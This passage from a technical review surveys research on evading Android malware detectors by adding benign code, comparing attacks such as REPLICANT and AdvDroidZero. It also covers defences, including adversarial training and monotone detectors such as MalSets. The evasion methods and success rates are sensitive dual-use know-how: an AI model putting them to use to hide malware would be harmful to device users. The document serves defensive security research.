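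Later measurements support them. Scano and colleagues repaired the attack's code and ran it on detectors trained on apps from 2014 to 2017. They compared it with an attack that edits the vector directly and can both add and remove features. The table shows the average number of features each attack changed.

| | Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the vector | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Altering the app, changes foreseen by the attack | 5.0 | 13.3 |
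| Altering the app, changes measured afterwards | 20.7 | 26.6 |

When the attacker edits only feature vectors, evading Sec-SVM takes about six times as many changes as evading Drebin. In real apps, the difference is less than 30%, because the added code changes so many features anyway. The attack predicted only a quarter of the changes it made to the apps when attacking Drebin, and half when attacking Sec-SVM.

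The altered apps were about 24% larger than the originals and differed from them in an average of 913 components, such as calls, permissions and text strings. So the changes to the app aren't small either, but this matters little to an attacker as long as the app still works.

### Do the altered apps still work?

Researchers usually checked very little before calling an altered app functional. Pierazzi and colleagues installed each app on an emulator and started it, while others checked only that the app could be rebuilt. Malware often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even though its harmful part no longer works.

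Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on real apps. Five had public code, but none had public code for its functionality tests. They examined three of the attacks more closely, running each original app and its altered version on a phone for four minutes. An altered app passed if it didn't crash and still made the Android calls that the original made.

| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without serious errors | Kept its behaviour |
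|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Li and Li, altered apps they had published | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack of 2023 | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The first row is for Drebin. Against Sec-SVM, the original code produced no apps. After one repair, all 100 apps could be built and installed, but none of the 50 tested ran properly. The attack would therefore have appeared completely successful if testing had stopped at installation.

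The figure of 32 comes from the study's results table, but its text gives 38. Li and Li's code produced no working packages from the apps in the audit, so the test used the packages they had released.

These results are hard to reconcile with the original reports, in which most alterations succeeded and the apps started. The attack's age may explain part of the difference. Scano and colleagues found that the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues depended heavily on the versions of several software tools, and they ran the apps on Android 11, released after the original experiment. The four apps in the first row are therefore better evidence that the attack is hard to reproduce than that it never worked.

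The behaviour test can also fail an app wrongly. Two apps in the study stopped working when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without any changes, and two runs of the same app may not make the same calls. But such cases can't account for failure counts as high as 18 and 42 out of 50.

A success rate should count only apps that evade the detector and still do what they did before. AdvDroidZero got 84% of the malware past Drebin within 40 attempts per app. Multiplying by the share of apps that kept their behaviour reduces this to about 48%. Against Sec-SVM, the rate falls from 89% to 51%. On the newer apps from the 2025 competition, AdvDroidZero's rate against Drebin was 31% before the correction and 18% after it.

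These corrections are estimates because they assume that evasive apps break as often as the others, and apps that needed more changes may break more often. The same calculation would lower the success rate of the repaired attack by Pierazzi and colleagues from 100% to 64%, which would still be a serious weakness in a detector.

### Seven detectors under the same attack

The experiments on altered apps so far mostly targeted linear detectors, so they can't show whether neural networks do any better. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors on 224,965 Google Play apps dated 2021 to 2024. An app counted as malicious if at least two VirusTotal scanners detected it, and about 10% did.

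Two of the detectors were linear (Sec-SVM and an SVM like Drebin's), one was a random forest and four were neural networks. The networks were DeepDrebin, the hierarchical contrastive classifier of Chen and colleagues, RAMDA and DRMD. RAMDA compresses an app's features before classifying it, and DRMD learns to classify by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. McFadden and colleagues trained each detector on three sets of features: Drebin's, cut to 10,000 features; APIGraph, which groups calls that do similar things and has 11,912; and RAMDA's own set, which has only 379.

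McFadden and colleagues' attack, REPLICANT, also uses reinforcement learning. The attacker sees only the detector's verdict, benign or malicious, and may submit an app at most 20 times. Everything else the attacker knows comes from a surrogate model trained on different apps. The permitted changes add pieces of code from benign apps. McFadden and colleagues gave nearly all the competing attacks the same set of changes, so that a better result would reflect better choices rather than more options.

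The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three feature sets. In each case, the surrogate was the same type of detector as the target and used the same features.

| Detector | REPLICANT | Attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.2% |
| Sec-SVM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | 93.3% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 96.5% | 94.5% | 57.9% |
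| RAMDA | 99.9% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
| Contrastive classifier | 98.7% | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | 90.2% | 25.2% | 16.8% |
| Mean | 96.6% | 77.7% | 62.6% |

Under the strongest attack, every detector withstood less than 10% of the attempts. The random forest did slightly better than the linear models, and DeepDrebin fell between them. The easiest and hardest detectors to evade were both neural networks, so we can infer little about how well a detector resists evasion from whether it is a neural network.

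By contrast, the older attack succeeded much less often against the forest and RAMDA than against the linear models. Against those two detectors, choosing changes at random worked better than this attack. As in the early comparisons, the low success rates reflect a poor match between attack and detector.

Random choice also did far better here than in Podschwadt and Takabi's experiments, where adding random features barely helped. One likely reason is that each change now adds a piece of real benign code, which can contain several features. The attacker also gets 20 attempts.

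DRMD lost its advantage when McFadden and colleagues changed the labels to count apps as malware only if at least four scanners detected them. In that test, REPLICANT evaded DRMD every time, the forest 93.8% of the time, and every other detector at least 99.8% of the time. The forest's advantage therefore looks more dependable, though it is small. It also appeared in the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues.

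An attacker often won't know what kind of detector the target is. McFadden and colleagues therefore tried all 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, varying the type of detector, the features and the year of the training data. REPLICANT succeeded 78.8% of the time on average, compared with 65.2% for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues and 59.4% for random choice. Its average was 87.4% when the surrogate shared only the target's features and not its type, and 78.8% again when it shared the type but not the features. Keeping the features secret thus seems to protect a detector more than keeping its type secret, though neither protects it well.

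McFadden and colleagues ran 379,680 attack evaluations in total, each testing one attack on one trained detector with a whole set of apps. With so many evaluations, chance is unlikely to explain the main differences, but there are still two limits on what the rates mean.

The success rates depend partly on the choice of test apps. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all seven detected beforehand. Detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed an average of 64% of the malware from 2022 with no attack, so the success rates describe the minority of malware that was easiest to recognize. Attacks also succeeded more often on malware newer than the training data. REPLICANT's average success rate was 70.0% on malware from the same year as the training data and 95.4% on malware from three years later.

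The other limit is that McFadden and colleagues calculated each change's effect on the features in advance and ran the evaluation on feature vectors. This is more realistic than editing features one by one, since every change corresponds to real code. But Scano and colleagues found in their audit that adding such code can change many more features than expected and can break the app. If only 64% of REPLICANT's apps kept their behaviour, as with the repaired version of the older attack, its average of 78.8% would drop to about 50%, but nobody has measured how many actually do.

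### Hardening the detectors

McFadden and colleagues then used REPLICANT to adversarially train all seven detectors, using Drebin's features. In each of 15 rounds per detector, they attacked it with full access to its scores, added the evasive examples to the training data and retrained it. The table shows the success of white-box attacks on the hardened detectors, and the detectors' F1 on unaltered apps in the first month of testing.

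| Detector | REPLICANT | Attack by Pierazzi and colleagues | F1 before hardening | F1 after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 81.7% | 73.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 78.7% | 60.8% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Contrastive classifier | 18.2% | 51.2% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
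| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 76.8% | 65.9% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 80.4% | 74.8% |

On average, hardening cut the success rates of both attacks to below 17%, but the older attack still evaded the contrastive classifier about half the time.

Even the linear SVM became hard to evade, but its F1 fell by eight points, and Sec-SVM's fell by 18. The forest and DeepDrebin kept nearly all of their accuracy, perhaps because they can respond to combinations of features. That doesn't explain why DRMD, also a network, lost 11 points.

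How well the detectors resisted evasion depended heavily on the attack used for training. When McFadden and colleagues hardened them with the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues instead, REPLICANT still succeeded 62.4% of the time on average. The linear SVM gained no protection from either attack. The attack used in training succeeded against the forest only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT succeeded 77.4% of the time. McFadden and colleagues think the older attack produces too little variety because it repeats the same few changes. DeepDrebin was an exception and resisted both attacks almost as well as when trained with REPLICANT.

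Hardening worked much less well against changes that were absent from the detector's training. In another test, the defender trained with half of the available pieces of benign code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of the pieces. The other half was benign code of the same general sort, so the detectors had mostly learned to resist the particular additions used in training, not additions in general.

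Ordinary updates to the detectors also weakened the protection. McFadden and colleagues retrained the seven detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps chosen by active learning, and averaged the results over time and across detectors. The attack in this table was prepared with full access to the detector's scores but was not adapted afterwards.

| Training | F1 on unaltered apps | Attack success rate |
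|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training repeated at every update | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Active learning recovered much of the accuracy the detectors had lost to drift, but it raised the attack's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. The newly labelled apps contained no attacked examples, so the updates did nothing to keep the detectors resistant. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update solved this problem with little loss in F1.

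The 0.6% figure is probably too optimistic for a real deployment, where attackers can also update their methods. It measures resistance to an old attack with a known set of changes, and the test with new pieces of code suggests that this resistance could disappear quickly.

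## Why added features hide malicious ones, and detectors that prevent it

Adversarial training mostly protects a detector against the kinds of additions it was trained on. A monotone detector offers a stronger guarantee because no addition can lower its malware score. Herzog and colleagues turned DeepDrebin into such a detector step by step and compared the result with twelve existing detectors. Their design is based on the explanation that benign additions hide malware because linear models and feed-forward networks both add up the contributions of an app's features.

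### How a sum loses evidence

Suppose a malicious feature contributes 3 to an app's score, and an attacker adds three benign features that contribute −1, −1 and −1.5. The sum falls from 3 to −0.5, so a linear detector with its threshold at zero now classifies the app as benign. But the malicious feature is still there, and the largest contribution is still 3.

Each of the 200 units in DeepDrebin's first hidden layer computes a sum like this. A sum of −0.5 switches the unit off, which is the cancellation effect from the earlier example with two pairs of features.

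An attack can also succeed without cancelling anything. Suppose the score is a malware unit's output minus a benign unit's output, and a malicious feature has set the malware unit's output to 3. Adding ten features that each contribute 0.4 to the benign unit raises its output from 0 to 4, so the score drops from 3 to −1. Each added feature is only weak evidence that the app is harmless, but together they outweigh the malicious feature. Herzog and colleagues call this accumulation. If the benign unit took the maximum of these contributions instead of their sum, its output would be 0.4 and the score would be 2.6.

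DeepDrebin showed signs of both effects. In a white-box attack on 109 malicious apps, the share of active malware units fell from 28% to 13%, and the share of active benign units rose from 18% to 29%. All 109 apps evaded detection.

Other networks responded differently. TIF trains a network like DeepDrebin to rely on patterns that stay stable over time. Under attack, its share of active malware units rose from 46% to 48%, while its share of active benign units rose from 38% to 51%, and the attack hid all 128 apps. In the contrastive classifier of Chen and colleagues, both shares changed by only one percentage point, yet the attack hid all 221 apps. Counting active units evidently misses much of the attack's effect, since a unit's output can change greatly without the unit switching on or off.

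Summation also can't explain every successful attack, since the same white-box attack completely evaded random forests and boosted trees. A decision tree tests features one at a time instead of adding up embeddings, but a benign feature can still send an app down a branch with a lower score. All these detectors are vulnerable because some added features can lower the score.

### From a sum to a maximum

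The remedy starts by treating an app as a set of features and embedding each one separately. *Deep Sets* (2017) describes the general form:

score = ρ(Σ φ(s)), summed over the features s in the app

Here φ is a network that turns one feature into a list of numbers, and ρ is a network that turns the sum into a score. DeepDrebin already has this form, with a simple lookup table as φ. Herzog and colleagues replaced the table with a small network of 512 hidden units and 200 outputs. A ReLU keeps the outputs from being negative, so features can no longer cancel each other inside the sum. The white-box attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time, which suggests that accumulation alone can hide malware.

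They then replaced the sum with a maximum:

rⱼ = max φⱼ(s), over the features s in the app

Each of the 200 numbers rⱼ now depends on a single feature, the one with the highest value for that number. *PointNet* (2016), which classifies three-dimensional shapes from sets of points, also takes a maximum. A limited set of "critical points" determines its result, and removing other points doesn't change it. In the malware networks that take a maximum, a median of 67% of the available pieces of benign code left the score unchanged when added.

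The maximum rules out some functions that an attacker could exploit. It doesn't let the network express anything new. According to a theorem in *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), the form with a sum can already represent any function of a set whose elements come from a countable collection.

Next, Herzog and colleagues changed how strings enter the network. DeepDrebin has no input for a string outside its fixed vocabulary. Their network uses a general text encoder from OpenAI, left unchanged during training, to turn any string into 3,072 numbers, which φ then reduces to 200. It can therefore use every string in an app, including those that first appeared after training.

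An attacker can still exploit the output layer. If that layer gives a benign unit a negative weight, an addition that raises the unit lowers the score. The last step is to allow no negative weights there. The score of an app with feature set S is then

f(S) = b + Σ wⱼ rⱼ(S), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

If an attacker adds any set of features A, two lines prove that the score can't fall:

rⱼ(S ∪ A) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(A)) ≥ rⱼ(S), for every j

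f(S ∪ A) − f(S) = Σ wⱼ (rⱼ(S ∪ A) − rⱼ(S)) ≥ 0

The proof holds for any number of added features and for an attacker who knows every weight. It also holds for any φ, since adding a feature doesn't change the embeddings of the features already present. Herzog and colleagues call the detector MalSets.

The table shows how each change affected both F1 without an attack and the success of two attacks. The random attacker knows which features the detector uses but not its scores.

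| Detector | F1, no attack | Random additions | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 77% | 100% |
| Separate embeddings, with a sum | 40.9% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Maximum instead of sum | 45.7% | 77% | 99.5% |
| Text encoder, same 10,000 strings | 42.9% | 64% | 97% |
| Text encoder, all strings | 48.1% | 54% | 96.5% |
| No negative output weights (MalSets) | 38.4% | 0% | 0% |

The changes before the last step made the network more accurate and harder to evade with random additions, but they gave almost no protection against a white-box attacker. Herzog and colleagues also changed the optimizer and gave malware more weight in training, which may explain some of the gain in the second row.

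The meaning of the strings seems to matter little. The text encoder lowered F1 on the same 10,000 strings and helped only when the network could use all the strings. A much simpler encoder, which hashes short runs of characters and uses no language model, gave an F1 of up to 49.1%.

Summing the embeddings instead of taking their maximum also makes the model monotone if the embeddings and output weights are all non-negative, because adding a feature then can't lower the sum or the output. When Herzog and colleagues tested this version, no attack evaded it, but its F1 was 36.3%, about two points below that of MalSets.

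### Why constraining DeepDrebin's last layer fails

Banning negative weights from DeepDrebin's output layer is not enough, because the first layer can still have them. An added feature can then lower a hidden unit's output, which lowers the score if the unit's output weight is positive. If the score is s = 2h − 1, where h is the output of the unit in the first example, then h is 3 and s is 5 before the attack. Adding the three benign features brings the unit's sum to −0.5, so h becomes 0 and s becomes −1.

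Herzog and colleagues trained such a network. The constraint lowered F1 from 37.5% to 17.5%, and the white-box attack still succeeded every time. With no negative weights in any layer, no attack succeeded, but F1 fell further, to 13.1%. *Mal2GCN* (2021) similarly reports that a Windows malware detector combining a graph network with a classifier was fully robust against injected benign code only when both parts were constrained.

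DeepDrebin's two outputs are another problem, because its malware score is the malicious output minus the benign one. Even if each output had only non-negative weights, their difference could have negative ones. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof by Chorowski and Zurada that a non-negative network with a softmax output can be turned into an equivalent network without the constraint. A monotone detector therefore needs a single malware output.

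### Twelve existing detectors under attack

The benchmark uses the same 224,965 Google Play apps as the REPLICANT experiments. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance from July 2022 to December 2024. All twelve detectors used the same 10,000 Drebin features. Every month, five attackers tried to hide the malware that each detector had caught.

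An attacker could add up to 100 pieces of benign code to an app, and one piece may contain several features. The blind attacker chose pieces at random. The informed random attacker did too, but knew which features the detectors used. EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero, both published attacks, use the detector's responses to guide their choices. The white-box attack, by Pierazzi and colleagues, chooses the piece that lowers the score most at each step. Herzog and colleagues calculated the pieces' effects on the features in advance and used those effects in the tests, so the rates don't account for apps that stop working.

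The table shows F1 without an attack and the success rate of each attack.

| Detector | F1 | Blind | Informed random | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5% | 67% | 97% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9% | 69% | 99.6% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Random forest | 38.3% | 79% | 93% | 92% | 80% | 100% |
| LSE-Forest | 24.2% | 88% | 98% | 98% | 88% | 100% |
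| LightGBM | 38.1% | 68% | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 50% | 77% | 99% | 30% | 100% |
| MalCertain | 29.9% | 83% | 96% | 82% | 86% | 96% |
| RAMDA | 36.3% | 12% | 15% | 37% | 15% | 64% |
| Contrastive classifier | 38.1% | 98% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| TIF | 39.6% | 57% | 90% | 99.5% | 47% | 100% |
| DRMD | 43.6% | 49% | 97% | 99.9% | 46% | 100% |

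LSE-Forest is a forest of decision trees whose resistance to small changes can be verified, but adding 100 pieces of code is a much larger change than the verification covers. MalCertain uses an SVM to correct a neural network's benign verdicts when they are uncertain.

The white-box attack was equally effective against linear detectors, tree ensembles and ordinary feed-forward networks. The success of the weaker attacks varied by detector. AdvDroidZero succeeded 30% of the time against DeepDrebin and about 80% of the time against Drebin and the random forest. But EvadeDroid evaded DeepDrebin more often than it evaded the random forest, and adding random pieces of code hid 98% of the malware that the contrastive classifier had caught. These results don't justify ranking networks above or below classical models in general.

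RAMDA is the only detector without a monotonicity constraint that resisted the white-box attack more than 5% of the time. It reconstructs each app's features from their compressed form and flags apps with a large reconstruction error, as well as those its classifier labels malicious. Additions that lead the classifier to label an app benign may also increase its reconstruction error.

RAMDA's lead may be due more to the choice of attack than to RAMDA itself, though. In the REPLICANT experiments, Pierazzi and colleagues' attack succeeded against RAMDA about as often as it did here, but REPLICANT's learned attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

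DRMD had the highest F1 of the twelve. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) train the network by reinforcement learning, treating each app as a separate one-step task. The network receives a reward for a correct verdict and an equal penalty for a wrong one. Both are about ten times larger for malware, which makes up a tenth of the apps, and both are larger for more recent apps. DRMD can also decline to classify an app and send it to an analyst, but Herzog and colleagues switched this option off.

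DRMD's lead depends on the test. Its designers used apps from 2021 to 2023 and labelled an app as malware only if at least four scanners detected it, while Herzog and colleagues required two. With Drebin features and no updates, DRMD's average F1 over time was 60.8%, 3.7 points below the best of the simpler detectors in that comparison.

### Retraining on attacked apps

In these attacks, the altered apps never entered the training data. Real attackers would submit altered apps from the start, and analysts would label some of them. Herzog and colleagues simulated this by applying the white-box attack to every malicious app from January 2022 onward and using the altered versions in the monthly updates.

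One attacker stopped adding code to an app as soon as the detector classified it as benign. This left many apps close to the threshold, where the detector's confidence is low and it is most likely to select them for labelling. A more careful attacker kept adding code until the detector classified the app as benign with confidence too high for it to be selected.

| Detector | Attack success, first attacker | F1 | Attack success, careful attacker | F1 |
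|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sec-SVM | 86% | 5.5% | 90% | 3.4% |
| Random forest | 80% | 7.5% | 73% | 7.1% |
| LightGBM | 81% | 9.1% | 83% | 5.4% |
| DeepDrebin | 55% | 17.4% | 50% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA | 36% | 25.2% | 34% | 25.8% |
| DRMD | 26% | 32.3% | 21% | 34.1% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 25% | 36.7% | 25% | 30.3% |
| MalSets | 0% | 38.4% | 0% | 38.4% |

Retraining helped several networks much more than it helped the linear detectors and tree ensembles. DeepDrebin and the random forest had both been completely vulnerable to the white-box attack before retraining, but DeepDrebin was clearly more robust afterward. Some networks benefited less, and the attack still succeeded 83% of the time against the contrastive classifier and 97% against TIF.

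The monotonicity constraint helps most when attacked apps don't reach the analysts and so can't be used for retraining. Without retraining on attacked apps, the white-box attack cut the F1 of the unconstrained version of MalSets from 48.1% to 2.3%. With retraining, the unconstrained version's F1 was 36.7% against the first attacker, less than two points below the monotone version's. The gap grew to eight points against the careful attacker.

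### The price of monotonicity

A monotone detector can't use a benign feature to lower an app's score. The next table shows how much this restriction reduces F1 when there is no attack.

| Type of detector | Unconstrained F1 | Monotone F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Text encoder and maximum, 10,000 strings | 42.9% | 35.0% |
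| Text encoder and maximum, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% |

MalSets loses almost ten points but still does about as well as the ordinary DeepDrebin, since the 0.9-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between training runs. Without an attack, DRMD remains five points ahead of MalSets.

Some of a monotone detector's errors are unavoidable. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, the detector must give the benign app at least as high a score, so it can't classify both correctly. This conflict is less common when the detector uses more strings, because they make it easier to tell the apps apart. Herzog and colleagues report the conflict for 32% of the malware with 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings.

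A detector can also reduce the conflict without the text encoder. A monotone network with a maximum, an ordinary lookup table and 100,000 strings had an F1 of 40.5%, two points higher than MalSets. But its confidence was less useful for identifying wrong verdicts, which matters when a detector has to choose apps for an analyst to review.

An earlier test on Android malware suggested a much smaller loss of accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, rebuilt DeepDrebin on the original Drebin data and banned negative weights in every layer. Grosse and colleagues' attack succeeded 96.7% of the time against the ordinary network and 0% against the constrained one. Both networks missed 6.29% of the malware, and the constraint raised the share of benign apps flagged from 0.21% to 0.75%.

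The malware in his data was from 2012 or earlier, and he didn't test the network on later apps. Malicious features alone may have been enough to recognize that older malware. In the 2026 benchmark, the same kind of constraint cut DeepDrebin's F1 by almost two-thirds on newer malware with looser labels.

Kouzemtchenko also tested distillation, which had looked promising in Grosse and colleagues' experiments. Direct attacks on his distilled networks rarely succeeded, but 95.3% of the examples he prepared against the ordinary network fooled a distilled one. Distillation had made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. A monotone network has no such hidden weakness to additions, because the proof holds however the attacker searches for them.

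### Monotone detectors on Windows

The monotone boosted trees in the benchmark are adapted from a Windows detector. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained the original on data from more than 1.1 million programs. When a monotone tree splits on a feature, training keeps the outputs for programs with the feature at least as high as those for programs without it. This makes each tree monotone, and so is their sum.

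At a false positive rate of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 62% of the malware, compared with 75% for ordinary boosted trees. Incer and colleagues call this difference the "cost of security". The monotonicity constraint accounts for only part of it, because they also removed about half of the 200,000 features, mainly those that an attacker could easily change in either direction.

They found a way to keep one kind of evidence that a program is harmless, a digital signature from a trusted company. An attacker can easily remove a signature but can't easily obtain one. They therefore used a feature that is 1 when the signature is missing, so an attacker can only raise it. This works only as long as attackers can't get trusted signatures. Microsoft reports that several malware families, including the ransomware LockerGoga, carried valid certificates, and its own monotone models ignore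 certificates for this reason.

A defender can also run a monotone detector beside an ordinary one and flag a program if either detector does. In Incer and colleagues' tests, one such pair caught 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, nearly as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and adding features to those programs can't hide them.

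Microsoft has used a similar combination in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. The monotone models detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but one of them blocked malware that no other model blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

How much accuracy a monotonic detector loses also depends on the kind of file. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone boosted trees had an average accuracy of 99% on a small collection of PDF files, with a false positive rate below 2%. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonicity to logs of running programs. Each new line in a log can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it, so harmless activity can't hide what the program has already done.

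### Changes that the proof doesn't cover

The proof assumes that an attacker who adds something to an app only adds features, which can be false even when the original code stays in place. Fleshman and colleagues trained a non-negative version of MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. An attack that appended bytes still succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the constraint. The constraint also lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%.

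The remaining 0.6% came from padding, a special value that MalConv uses to fill the unused part of its input. The network had learned to treat this value as slightly malicious. Appended bytes replaced some of the padding and so removed evidence that the file was malicious. *Mal2GCN* cites later studies in which non-negative MalConv was still vulnerable to appended bytes.

Features that measure proportions cause a similar problem, because adding one thing lowers the share of everything else. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) tested a monotone network on a standard set of Windows features that includes such proportions. The monotone network withstood all eight attacks for 71.5% of the malware, compared with 82% for an ordinary network. Both networks withstood every attack when they used 40 features chosen because they were hard to lower.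 Drebin's features are better suited to a monotone detector, since each one records only whether a string is present.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. This result is of limited help in building a robust detector, because the transformed feature can be the detector's own verdict. That verdict is monotone if additions never change it from malicious to benign, but computing it requires already having the robust detector.

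MalSets has no guarantee against an attacker who removes or renames malicious features. Herzog and colleagues tested only additions, and they call it an open problem to remove malicious features from a real app without breaking the malware. Removing any feature from a monotone detector's input can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so their claim that monotonicity protects against the removal of benign features doesn't follow from their proof.

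The evidence on accuracy comes from a single dataset, and the choice of dataset can affect scores a lot. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on two collections of apps from the same years and found consistently higher F1 scores on one of them. Herzog and colleagues chose their dataset because it avoids several known sources of bias. For example, it dates apps by when they appeared on Google Play, since old malware often reappears years after its creation.

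Monotonicity also doesn't prevent data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. An attacker might add malicious features to benign apps that later enter the training set with benign labels. If training then pushes such an app's score below the threshold, a monotone detector must also classify malware as benign if all of the malware's features occur in that app.
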